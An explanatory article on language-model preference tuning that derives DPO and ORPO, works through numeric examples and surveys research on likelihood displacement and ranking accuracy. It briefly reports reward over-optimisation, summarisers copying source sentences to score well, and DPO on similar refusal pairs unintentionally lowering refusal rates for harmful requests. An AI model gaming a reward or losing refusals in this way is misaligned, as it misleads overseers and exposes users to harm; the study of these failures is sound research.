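# DPO, ORPO and corrupted instructions as negative feedback

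## How language models are trained on preferences

Preference tuning is a stage in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers give the model pairs of texts, usually two responses to the same instruction, with a label for the better one, and adjust the model to favour that one. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the pairs and a second model learns to predict their judgements. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) are simpler and train the model on the pairs directly. All of these methods need a worse text as well as a better one, and writing or generating the worse one and then judging it takes work. A corrupted instruction, edited so that a good response no longer satisfies it, is another possible source of negative examples.

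Preference tuning comes late in training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, most of them from the web. The resulting model continues text, which is different from answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, was given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush's name, followed by text about executive orders, an internet gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama further, answered in two sentences.

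Practitioners call this further training post-training. Lambert divides it into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Most recent innovation has been in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but developers still use preference data. Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs, and the last training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences.

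### The probability of a response

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce a response, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Write x for the instruction and y for a response made up of tokens t1, t2 and so on up to tn. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the instruction and on the tokens before it:

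P(y | x) = P(t1 | x) × P(t2 | x, t1) × … × P(tn | x, t1, …, tn−1)

A language model is in this sense a probability distribution over responses, one distribution for each instruction. The product of a hundred numbers below one is extremely small, so researchers work with its natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

log P(y | x) = log P(t1 | x) + log P(t2 | x, t1) + … + log P(tn | x, t1, …, tn−1)

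Log-probabilities are zero or negative, and closer to zero means more probable. If each of a response's 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.37, each contributes −1 and the response has a log-probability of −100, which is a probability of roughly 4 in 10^44. Such small probabilities are normal because there are astronomically many ways to word a hundred-token text. The important quantity is the difference between two log-probabilities. A difference of 10 means that one text is e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable as the other.

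Extra tokens can only lower the sum, so a long response tends to have a lower log-probability than a short one of the same quality. Dividing by the number of tokens removes most of this effect. The response above has a per-token average of −1, and so would a 200-token response with a log-probability of −200. Some training methods use the sum and others the average, which affects how they treat length.

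### Two instructions and two responses

An example with invented numbers makes this concrete. Instruction x1 asks for a short first-person story about a lighthouse keeper. Instruction x2 asks for the same story in the third person. Response y1 is a first-person story that satisfies x1, response y2 is a third-person story that satisfies x2, and each is 100 tokens long. Before any preference tuning, the model gives them these log-probabilities:

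| | y1 (first-person story) | y2 (third-person story) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 (asks for first person) | −100 | −110 |
| x2 (asks for third person) | −105 | −95 |

The per-token averages are −1.00 and −1.10 in the upper row, and −1.05 and −0.95 in the lower. Under each instruction, the matching story is already the more probable of the two. The model may still sometimes write in the wrong person, because y1 and y2 are only two of the many stories it could produce. Further training is meant to make it use the correct person more reliably.

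### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to do that. Developers collect instructions with good responses and train the model to make those responses more probable. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative log-probability of the response:

SFT loss = −log P(y | x)

For x1 and y1, the loss starts at 100, or 1.00 per token, and each training step changes the model's parameters to reduce it. Developers use the same loss in pretraining, but here, as Lambert describes, they exclude the instruction's tokens from it so that the model learns to write responses rather than predict what users will ask.

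SFT on this example uses only one cell of the table, and y2 does not appear in the loss. The probabilities of all possible responses to x1 must add up to one, so raising the probability of y1 lowers the probability of other responses, but the loss does not determine which ones. The third-person story has the same subject as y1 and probably shares many of its phrases, so training on y1 could easily make that story more probable too. According to Lambert, SFT adjusts the model token by token towards a specific text, whereas preference tuning works on whole responses and includes negative feedback about the kinds of response to avoid.

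### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The negative feedback comes from a preference pair, which consists of an instruction x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, where w and l stand for "win" and "lose". In the example, y1 is the chosen response to x1 and y2 is the rejected one.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of RLHF to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried having people score each response, but found that they struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores. The researchers therefore asked people to pick the best of four responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labellers rank four to nine responses at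 a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per instruction.

Comparisons are noisy as well. The labellers whom Ouyang and colleagues hired had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A method that treated every label as certain would be learning a good deal of noise, so researchers use a statistical model in which the better response wins often but not always. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the probability of one response beating another depends on the difference between their rewards:

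P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose that under x1, y1 has a reward of 3 and y2 has a reward of 1. The difference is 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the model predicts that a judge will prefer the first-person story about 88 times in 100. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5. The difference in rewards is the logarithm of the odds, so a difference of 2 means odds of e^2, or about 7.4 to 1.

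Only differences between rewards affect the predicted preference, so rewards of 103 and 101 would give the same 88%. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any quantity that depends only on the instruction to the reward leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Comparisons between responses to x1 can therefore show that y1 is better than y2 under x1, but not whether a reward of 3 under x1 is better or worse than a reward of 3 under x2.

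### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF puts these pieces together in three steps. The version that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT became the standard reference.

The first step is SFT. Labellers wrote model answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on a dataset of about 13,000 prompts.

In the second step the team trained a reward model on labellers' rankings for about 33,000 prompts. A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in an instruction and a response and puts out a single number instead of probabilities for the next token. Its loss comes straight from the Bradley-Terry formula:

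reward-model loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the reward model gives the preferred response a score of 3 and the other a score of 1, the loss is about 0.13. If it reversed the scores, the loss would be about 2.13, and training would push them towards the labellers' order. Because the zero point is arbitrary, the team then shifted all the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

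The third step needs instructions but no human labels, and InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts for it. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. This cycle repeats many times, and the model always trains on text it has just produced.

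Left alone, this third step goes wrong. The reward model is an approximation, accurate only for text similar to the responses that labellers compared. A language model under strong pressure to raise its score can drift into text that scores well and reads badly, a problem known as over-optimisation. Lambert lists some of the symptoms, among them repeated passages, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters. The standard remedy is to charge the model for moving away from where it started. Developers keep a frozen copy of the SFT model, the reference model, and subtract a penalty that grows as the two come apart. In the notation of the field, π_θ(y | x) is the probability of a response under the model in training and π_ref(y | x) its probability under the reference model. The aim of the third step is then to maximise

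average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over instructions and over the responses that the model in training writes to them. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) × log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The penalty is the average change in log-probability between the reference model and the trained model over all possible responses, weighted by each response's probability under the trained model. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. It is large when the trained model gives high probability to text that the reference model is very unlikely to produce. The number β sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward, so a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.

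Developers cannot sum over all possible responses, so they use the responses that the model samples during training to estimate the divergence. Suppose the model generates y1 in response to x1, and training has raised the log-probability of y1 from −100 to −92. The log ratio is 8, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.8, which reduces a reward of 3 to 2.2. Raising the probability of y1 further would increase the penalty, and at some point that increase would outweigh the extra reward.

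Ziegler and colleagues measured this trade-off on a task where they knew the true reward, which was a classifier's score for positive sentiment. Models allowed to move further from the starting model earned more reward but wrote less natural text. The KL penalty also helped define the task, since people judged only the style of the continuations and the penalty kept them coherent and on topic.

A penalty for strange text does not protect against every flaw in the reward. When the same team trained models to summarise articles on 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The team had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not told them to penalise copying, and some labellers may have used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Copied sentences are fluent and plausible, so the penalty does little to discourage them.

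Even so, the gains over SFT can be large. Labellers preferred the responses of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of an SFT model of the same size about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the model had merely adapted to the tastes of the people who trained it by using a second group of labellers who had produced none of the training data. This group's rankings were similar.

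RLHF is complex because it requires several models and a loop in which the language model keeps generating new text. Rafailov and colleagues proposed DPO to pursue the same objective from a fixed set of preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

### Along a row or down a column

RLHF always compares entries in the same row of the table. The instruction stays fixed and the response varies, so this is a response contrast. Under x1, y1 is 10 higher than y2, and under x2, y2 is 10 higher than y1. Both entries in a row belong to the same probability distribution, so any probability given to one story is unavailable to the other.

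Each column of the table also gives an instruction contrast, which keeps the response fixed and varies the instruction. The first-person story has a log-probability of −100 under the instruction that asks for it and −105 under the one that does not. This gap of 5 means the story is about 150 times as probable under the right instruction. For the third-person story, the gap is 15, from −95 to −110, or a factor of about 3.3 million. This comparison needs only one story, and the second instruction can be a corrupted version of the first, with "first person" changed to "third person", so nobody has to write a bad response.

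Comparisons along a row and down a column both subtract one entry from another, but the entries in a column come from two different distributions. The probability of y1 can rise under both x1 and x2, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one separately for each instruction. Bradley-Terry rewards are also determined only up to a term that depends only on the instruction. This term cancels in a comparison along a row, where both responses have the same instruction, but remains in a comparison down a column.

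## Direct preference optimisation

DPO trains a language model on preference pairs with a single loss, much as supervised fine-tuning trains it on good responses. Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss by working out which model would maximise the RLHF objective for a given reward, then rearranging the result so that the model's own probabilities replace the reward.

### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

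The derivation starts from the objective in the last step of RLHF, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For one instruction x, written as a sum over all possible responses, it is

Σ_y π(y | x) × [ r(x, y) − β × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

The problem is to find the distribution π that makes this sum as large as possible. Dividing by −β gives an equivalent problem, which is to make the following sum as small as possible:

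Σ_y π(y | x) × [ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y)/β ]

The term r(x, y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(x, y)/β), so it can move inside the other logarithm:

Σ_y π(y | x) × log( π(y | x) / [ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) ] )

This has the form of a KL divergence between π and the expression in square brackets. That expression is not yet a probability distribution, because its values over all responses need not add up to one. Dividing it by its own total solves the problem. The total is the partition function Z(x), and the rescaled expression is π*:

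Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The sum now equals KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) depends on the instruction, the reference model and the reward, but not on π, so the choice of π affects only the divergence. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is π*.

The optimal model's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. In the running example, y1 has a reward of 3 under x1 and y2 a reward of 1, and the reference model's log-probability is 10 higher for y1 than for y2. In the optimal model this gap is 10 + (3 − 1)/β, which is 12 if β is 1 and 30 if β is 0.1.

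Nobody can compute π* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 different texts of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β × log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β × log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same instruction, so the term β × log Z(x) is the same in both rewards and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining quantities are all probabilities that a model can compute by reading the response once. Putting the model in training, π_θ, in the place of π* and inserting the difference into the reward-model loss gives

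DPO loss = −log σ( β × log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β × log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

DPO uses the loss that trains a reward model in RLHF, with β × log(π_θ/π_ref) as the reward. Researchers call this quantity the implicit reward, and the margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that writing the reward in this form loses no generality, as long as the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. Reward functions that differ by a term that depends only on the instruction predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal model. Exactly one in each such group has the form β × log(π/π_ref). DPO therefore has the same optimum as RLHF. This equivalence assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and it applies to perfect solutions, not to a real model after a few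 thousand training steps on a limited set of pairs.

### The loss on the two stories

Let y1 be the chosen response to x1 and y2 the rejected one, with β at 0.1. Suppose that some training produces these log-probabilities:

| | Reference model | After training | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 (chosen) | −100 | −98 | +2 | 0.2 |
| y2 (rejected) | −110 | −114 | −4 | −0.4 |

Before training, the model and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero. The margin is then zero, so σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Every pair starts at this loss, whatever the reference model's probabilities. After training, the margin is 0.2 − (−0.4) = 0.6. The implied probability that a judge prefers y1 is σ(0.6), about 0.65, and the loss is 0.437.

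The DPO loss depends only on how far the two log-probabilities have moved since training began, so the original gap of 10 in favour of y1 does not affect it.

### The gradient, β and the reference model

Training changes the model's parameters in the direction that reduces the loss, which is the opposite of the gradient. Write r̂ for the implicit reward and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters. For one pair,

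∇ loss = −β × σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) × [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x) ]

The part in square brackets raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with equal force. The sigmoid in front of it is a weight between zero and one that depends on how well the model already separates the pair. At the start of training, the weight is 0.5. At a margin of 0.6 it is 0.35, and at a margin of 5 it is less than 0.01, so pairs the model has learned have little further effect. At a margin of −0.6, where the implicit rewards are in the wrong order, the weight is 0.65.

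Without the weight, training would keep lowering the probability of the rejected response indefinitely. Rafailov and colleagues tried such a method, unlikelihood training, as a baseline. On summarisation it produced text that was mostly the word "when", and they left it out of their larger comparisons.

β determines how far the probabilities must move before the weight fades. To reach a margin of 3, where the weight is about 0.05, the gap between the two log-probabilities has to grow by 30 if β is 0.1 but only by 6 if β is 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 for summarisation and 0.1 elsewhere. The right value varies, and a poor one can cancel the benefit of training. Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on human preferences and tested it on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades the answers. With β at 0.1 the model scored 6.722,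 slightly below the 6.753 of the SFT model it started from. With β tuned to 0.00625 it scored 7.184.

The reference model is normally the SFT model that wrote the responses in the dataset. Developers who use a public dataset often do not have that model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses and using it as both the reference and the starting point for DPO. Otherwise the pairs may consist of text that the reference model would hardly ever write.

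Wrong labels are another concern. The loss on a single pair falls towards zero as the margin grows, so the model can become very confident about a preference that rests on one person's mistake. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) describe DPO as sensitive to such noise and prone to overfitting. Their variant adds a penalty for confident predictions on pairs where the judges were divided. However, when Devanathan and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in half of the human-labelled pairs, which removes all information about which response was better, the MT-Bench score barely changed, from 6.722 to 6.703. At the default β, MT-Bench scores probably reflected little of what the model had learned from the preferences, since DPO can hardly be immune to meaningless labels.

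### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

The sentiment task gave the cleanest comparison because the true reward was known: it came from a sentiment classifier. GPT-2-large continued the opening words of film reviews in a positive tone. The team sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to form six preference pairs per opening. They then trained models with several methods and settings, 22 runs in all, and recorded each model's reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. At every level of divergence, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, even when PPO was trained on the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward model. Both methods have the same objective, so the difference lay in how well they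 optimised it.

For summarisation, the team trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks tokens). PPO's results fell sharply at higher temperatures, while DPO's were more stable. In a separate test, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The team also tested both models on news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

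When asked only which summary was better, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the team used a prompt that also asked for concision. With that prompt, GPT-4 agreed with human judges on 67% of the comparisons between DPO and PPO, and the human judges agreed with one another on 65%.

The dialogue experiment used 170,000 conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and a 2.8-billion-parameter model, Pythia. When GPT-4 was used to compare responses, DPO was the only computationally practical method that improved on the dataset's chosen responses. It did about as well as sampling 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The team used this best-of-128 method as a rough substitute for RLHF, because they could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the base Pythia model.

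These results made DPO attractive because it matched or beat a much more complicated procedure on small models, but they did not settle which method is better. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) cites three studies from 2024 in which models trained with DPO often did worse than those trained with conventional RLHF.

### Likelihood displacement

The loss depends on the difference between two changes, so very different outcomes can have the same loss. Suppose training had moved y1 from −100 to −104 and y2 from −110 to −120. The implicit rewards would be −0.4 and −1.0, so the margin would still be 0.6 and the loss 0.437. But the first-person story, which the model was supposed to learn to write, would be about 55 times less probable than before training.

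Likelihood displacement, a fall in the probability of chosen responses, is common. Several groups reported in 2024 that DPO tends to lower the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses. The lost probability has to go to other responses. This is harmless if they are other good first-person stories, but they could also be third-person stories or text that has nothing to do with lighthouses. The loss contains no term for any of these.

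Cho and colleagues argue that the loss favours this outcome because the rejected response has more influence on it. In their example, the chosen response has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising the chosen response's probability to 1 would add only 0.92 to the gap between the log-probabilities. Lowering the rejected response's to 0.01 would add 2.3, and lowering it further would widen the gap without limit. The loss can therefore approach zero almost regardless of the chosen response's probability. When they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over a small part of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, both log-probabilities fell and the rejected one fell faster.

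The argument works best for short answers. A 100-token story with a log-probability of −100 is far below the maximum of 0, and the gradient has the same magnitude for the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. The shape of the loss explains why displacement is possible, but not why it affects some pairs much more than others.

### Similar pairs and their effects

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, traced the difference to how similarly the model represents the two responses. They began with the simplest possible case, running DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. Each prompt contained a statement for the model to agree or disagree with. Before running DPO, they fine-tuned the model on the preferred words.

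Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" raised the probabilities of "Maybe", "No" and "Never". Pairs with opposite meanings were safer. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" still reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes".

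This happens because a language model computes probabilities by comparing vectors. It represents the text so far as a vector, a long list of numbers, and has another vector for every token in its vocabulary. The better a token's vector aligns with the text's vector, the more probable the token. A DPO step moves the text's vector towards the vector for "No" and away from the vector for "Never". These two vectors are similar, so much of what they share cancels. The remaining direction may have little to do with "No", and the tokens that gain most are those that align with it, which in these models sometimes included "Yes".

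Longer responses add a further effect, because the model forms a new vector after every token. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity for this case, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Add up the model's vectors over all positions in the chosen response to get H_w, and do the same for the rejected response to get H_l. Then

CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

where the dot stands for the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. A higher score means a more similar pair and, according to the theory, more displacement. The derivation makes a strong simplification: it treats the vectors as free parameters that training can adjust one by one.

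The prediction nevertheless held up in real training. The team ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking and trained models on each group separately. The higher a group's scores, the more the log-probabilities of its chosen responses fell, and in the low-scoring groups they rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. The shared wording of the two stories in the lighthouse example, which differ mainly in their pronouns, is therefore not enough to establish that they are a risky pair.

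Displacement can make a model more likely to do what the training was meant to prevent. Razin and colleagues used DPO to make two chat models refuse harmful requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every request, an automatic judge labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals and DPO had to favour one over the other. As in the "No" and "Never" example, probability moved to the opposite answer, which here meant complying with the request. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

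The team chose conditions in which harm was likely and easy to measure. They note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is frequently harmless there.

### Repairs to the data and the loss

One remedy is to remove pairs whose two responses are similar. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% gave comparable results, but keeping more made the rates fall again, so this remedy means discarding at least 85% of the data.

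Other remedies change the loss. The most common adds the SFT loss on the chosen response, multiplied by a constant α. Cho and colleagues call this combination DPO+NLL, after "negative log-likelihood", another name for the SFT loss. (Odds-ratio preference optimisation has a supervised term of this kind built in.) DPO-Positive leaves the loss alone while the chosen response is at least as probable as it was under the reference model, and adds a penalty when it becomes less probable:

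DPO-Positive loss = −log σ( margin − λ × max(0, −r̂(x, y_w)) )

Cho and colleagues proposed a third version, Bounded-DPO. In the DPO loss, they replaced the trained model's probability for the rejected response with a mixture, λ × π_θ(y_l | x) + (1 − λ) × π_ref(y_l | x). With λ at 0.5, the mixture cannot fall below half of the reference model's probability, so making the rejected response ever less likely does little to reduce the loss.

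The running example shows how the losses differ. The table gives each of them before training and for the two outcomes that DPO scores equally, with α and DPO-Positive's λ set to 1 and Bounded-DPO's λ to 0.5:

| Loss | Before training (−100, −110) | Chosen response rises (−98, −114) | Chosen response falls (−104, −120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| DPO+NLL | 100.693 | 98.437 | 104.437 |
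| DPO-Positive | 0.693 | 0.437 | 0.598 |
| Bounded-DPO | 0.693 | 0.568 | 0.872 |

DPO-Positive ranks the two outcomes correctly, but at this setting its loss is still lower for the displaced outcome than for the untrained model. A λ above 1.5 would reverse that. Under Bounded-DPO, the displaced outcome has a higher loss than the untrained model. Cho and colleagues proved that if the Bounded-DPO loss falls at every step, the chosen response keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its original probability, where λ is Bounded-DPO's own parameter.

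The main objection to DPO+NLL is that the SFT term is much larger than the DPO term. With β at 0.1 and α at 1, the SFT term pushes the chosen response up at least ten times as hard as the DPO term, and the imbalance grows as the DPO weight shrinks. In the Qwen experiment, this drove the probability of the chosen responses towards 100% and took the model far from the reference. A much smaller α leaves the original problem in place. In the refusal experiments of Razin and colleagues, the SFT term prevented refusal rates from falling, but filtering the data raised them further.

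Cho and colleagues compared the methods on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO+NLL | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

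Bounded-DPO scored highest each time, but the differences are small and the team ran each configuration only once. On the strictest IFEval measure, its lead over DPO with the smaller model is about 14 prompts. The order of the other methods changes from column to column. Plain DPO also improved on the SFT model, which scored 23.03 on IFEval at the smaller size, so DPO was useful despite its known flaw.

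### Pairs in the wrong order

Because DPO measures change from the reference model, a low loss does not guarantee that the chosen response is more probable than the rejected one. For example, the reference model might give a different pair log-probabilities of −110 for the chosen response and −100 for the rejected one. If training moves them to −108 and −104, the margin is 0.6 and the loss is 0.437, the same as for the stories, but the rejected response is still 55 times as probable as the chosen one. Reversing the order requires the gap to change by more than 10, which corresponds to a margin above 1 and a loss below 0.313. If the reference model had favoured the rejected response by 30, the loss would have to fall below 0.049, and by then the pair's weight would be so small that it would contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

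Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Widely used open models trained with DPO or RLHF scored below 60% on most common preference datasets. On AlpacaFarm, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% of pairs correctly by total probability and 54% by average probability per token. Chosen responses tend to be longer, which lowers their total probability, but even the per-token figure is close to chance.

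Even a perfect solution to the DPO objective can leave some pairs in the wrong order, but this explains only a small part of the shortfall. Chen and colleagues derived the ranking that such a solution would produce. If a proportion a of judges prefers the chosen response, then at the optimum

gap between log-probabilities = reference model's gap + (1/β) × log( a / (1 − a) )

With β at 0.1 and 73% of judges in favour, the second term is about 9.9, just short of what the pair above would need, though most pairs need less. Zephyr-7B-DPO's ideal accuracy was between 90% and 100% over a range of β values, but the model achieved 42%. The team attribute the difference to the DPO objective, which they consider poorly suited to correcting the reference model's errors. In their experiments, DPO rarely reversed an order that the reference model had wrong, and they proved that even mild errors can be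 extremely hard to correct. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses did not help much either, which is unsurprising since it provides no information about the rejected ones.

A DPO model can write better responses without having learned to rank the pairs it was trained on. Ranking accuracy concerns two particular texts, and the model may never write either of them. Chen and colleagues do not recommend it as a measure of quality. Early in training, ranking accuracy and the rate at which judges preferred the model's own responses rose together. Once the model had moved far from the reference model, they moved in opposite directions.

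### DPO in 2025 and 2026

DPO learns from a fixed set of response pairs, while online reinforcement learning scores text that the model has just written. If a DPO model starts producing a new kind of bad response, no pair in its data will correct it. Developers can reduce this problem by running DPO in rounds, each with newly labelled responses from the latest version of the model. Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that this iterative form was becoming more common. It requires some of the generation and judging that DPO was designed to avoid, but still needs no reinforcement learning algorithm.

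Reinforcement learning leads on tasks with checkable answers, but DPO remains useful where quality is judged by comparison. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, used it to train a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model from Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. After SFT, they ran DPO once over more than 100,000 pairs, with β at 0.1, to improve writing, instruction following and safety. The report compares the model only with others from 2023 and 2024, so the recipe may be older than its publication date. One small model also cannot show how common the practice is.

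The team built the pairs differently for each purpose. For writing, a reward model scored several responses from the language model. For instruction following, people wrote and labelled the pairs, and the team highlights control of response length as a success. For safety, the team first used refusals written by people as the chosen responses. The SFT model assigned such text very low probability, and training on it made the model refuse too often and lose other skills. Training on refusals that the SFT model generated under a special system prompt did not have these effects.

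On the team's own test of more than 300 prompts, DPO improved writing and answers to open-ended questions. Instruction following improved modestly, and knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. These results fit how DPO works, since it changes how likely a model is to give each of its possible responses. They also suggest that DPO is a poor way to teach a model new facts or skills.

DPO is still the standard baseline in research. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, tested it against newer methods on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an automatic judge compares responses and the score corrects for length. With Gemma-2-9b-it, DPO won 66.9% of comparisons. SimPO, which uses per-token averages and no reference model, won 73.1%. Sun's own method won 78.2%, but Sun chose its settings by their scores on the same benchmark, which probably inflates its result. Sun's method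 adds a third, unjudged response to each pair, the one that the reference model would write by always choosing the most probable token. Whenever the model in training still ranks the pair in the wrong order, the loss also penalises this response as a negative example.

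## Odds-ratio preference optimisation

ORPO does supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference tuning in a single stage, without a reference model. Its loss is the SFT loss on the chosen response plus a penalty that shrinks as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) proposed it in *ORPO* after studying how SFT affects responses it is not meant to teach.

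### Fine-tuning also raises rejected responses

The team fine-tuned OPT-350M on only the chosen responses in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, and tracked the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses throughout training. Both rose, and some rejected responses became more probable than the chosen ones.

The SFT loss depends only on the probability of the correct next token at each position in the chosen response. Training lowers the probability of other tokens at that position, but a rejected response soon diverges from the chosen one, and the model must then predict tokens in contexts that are not in the training text. Its predictions there depend on what it has learned in general, such as the topic and how an assistant writes in a dialogue, and this general learning makes both responses more probable.

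This result comes from one small model on one dataset, but it fits the later finding by Chen and colleagues that fine-tuning on chosen responses does little to correct the order of badly ranked pairs.

### Odds and the ORPO loss

ORPO works with per-token averages. For a response of n tokens, let p be the exponential of the average log-probability per token:

p(y | x) = exp( (1/n) × log P(y | x) )

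This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The odds and the odds ratio follow from it:

odds(y | x) = p(y | x) / (1 − p(y | x))

OR = odds(y_w | x) / odds(y_l | x)

The full loss is

ORPO loss = −log p(y_w | x) − λ × log σ( log OR )

The first term is the SFT loss per token. The second is the odds-ratio penalty, and λ sets its weight.

Hong and colleagues say that odds of k mean the model is k times as likely to generate the response as not to generate it. That would be true if p were the probability of the whole response, but p is an average over tokens. Without averaging, the odds ratio would be practically the same as a probability ratio. The first-person story, for example, has a total probability of about 4 in 10^44, so one minus that probability is practically one, and the odds would practically equal the probability. Averaging also limits the effect of length, and *RainbowPO*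 (2024), a framework that combines several preference-tuning methods, classes averaging as a form of length regularisation.

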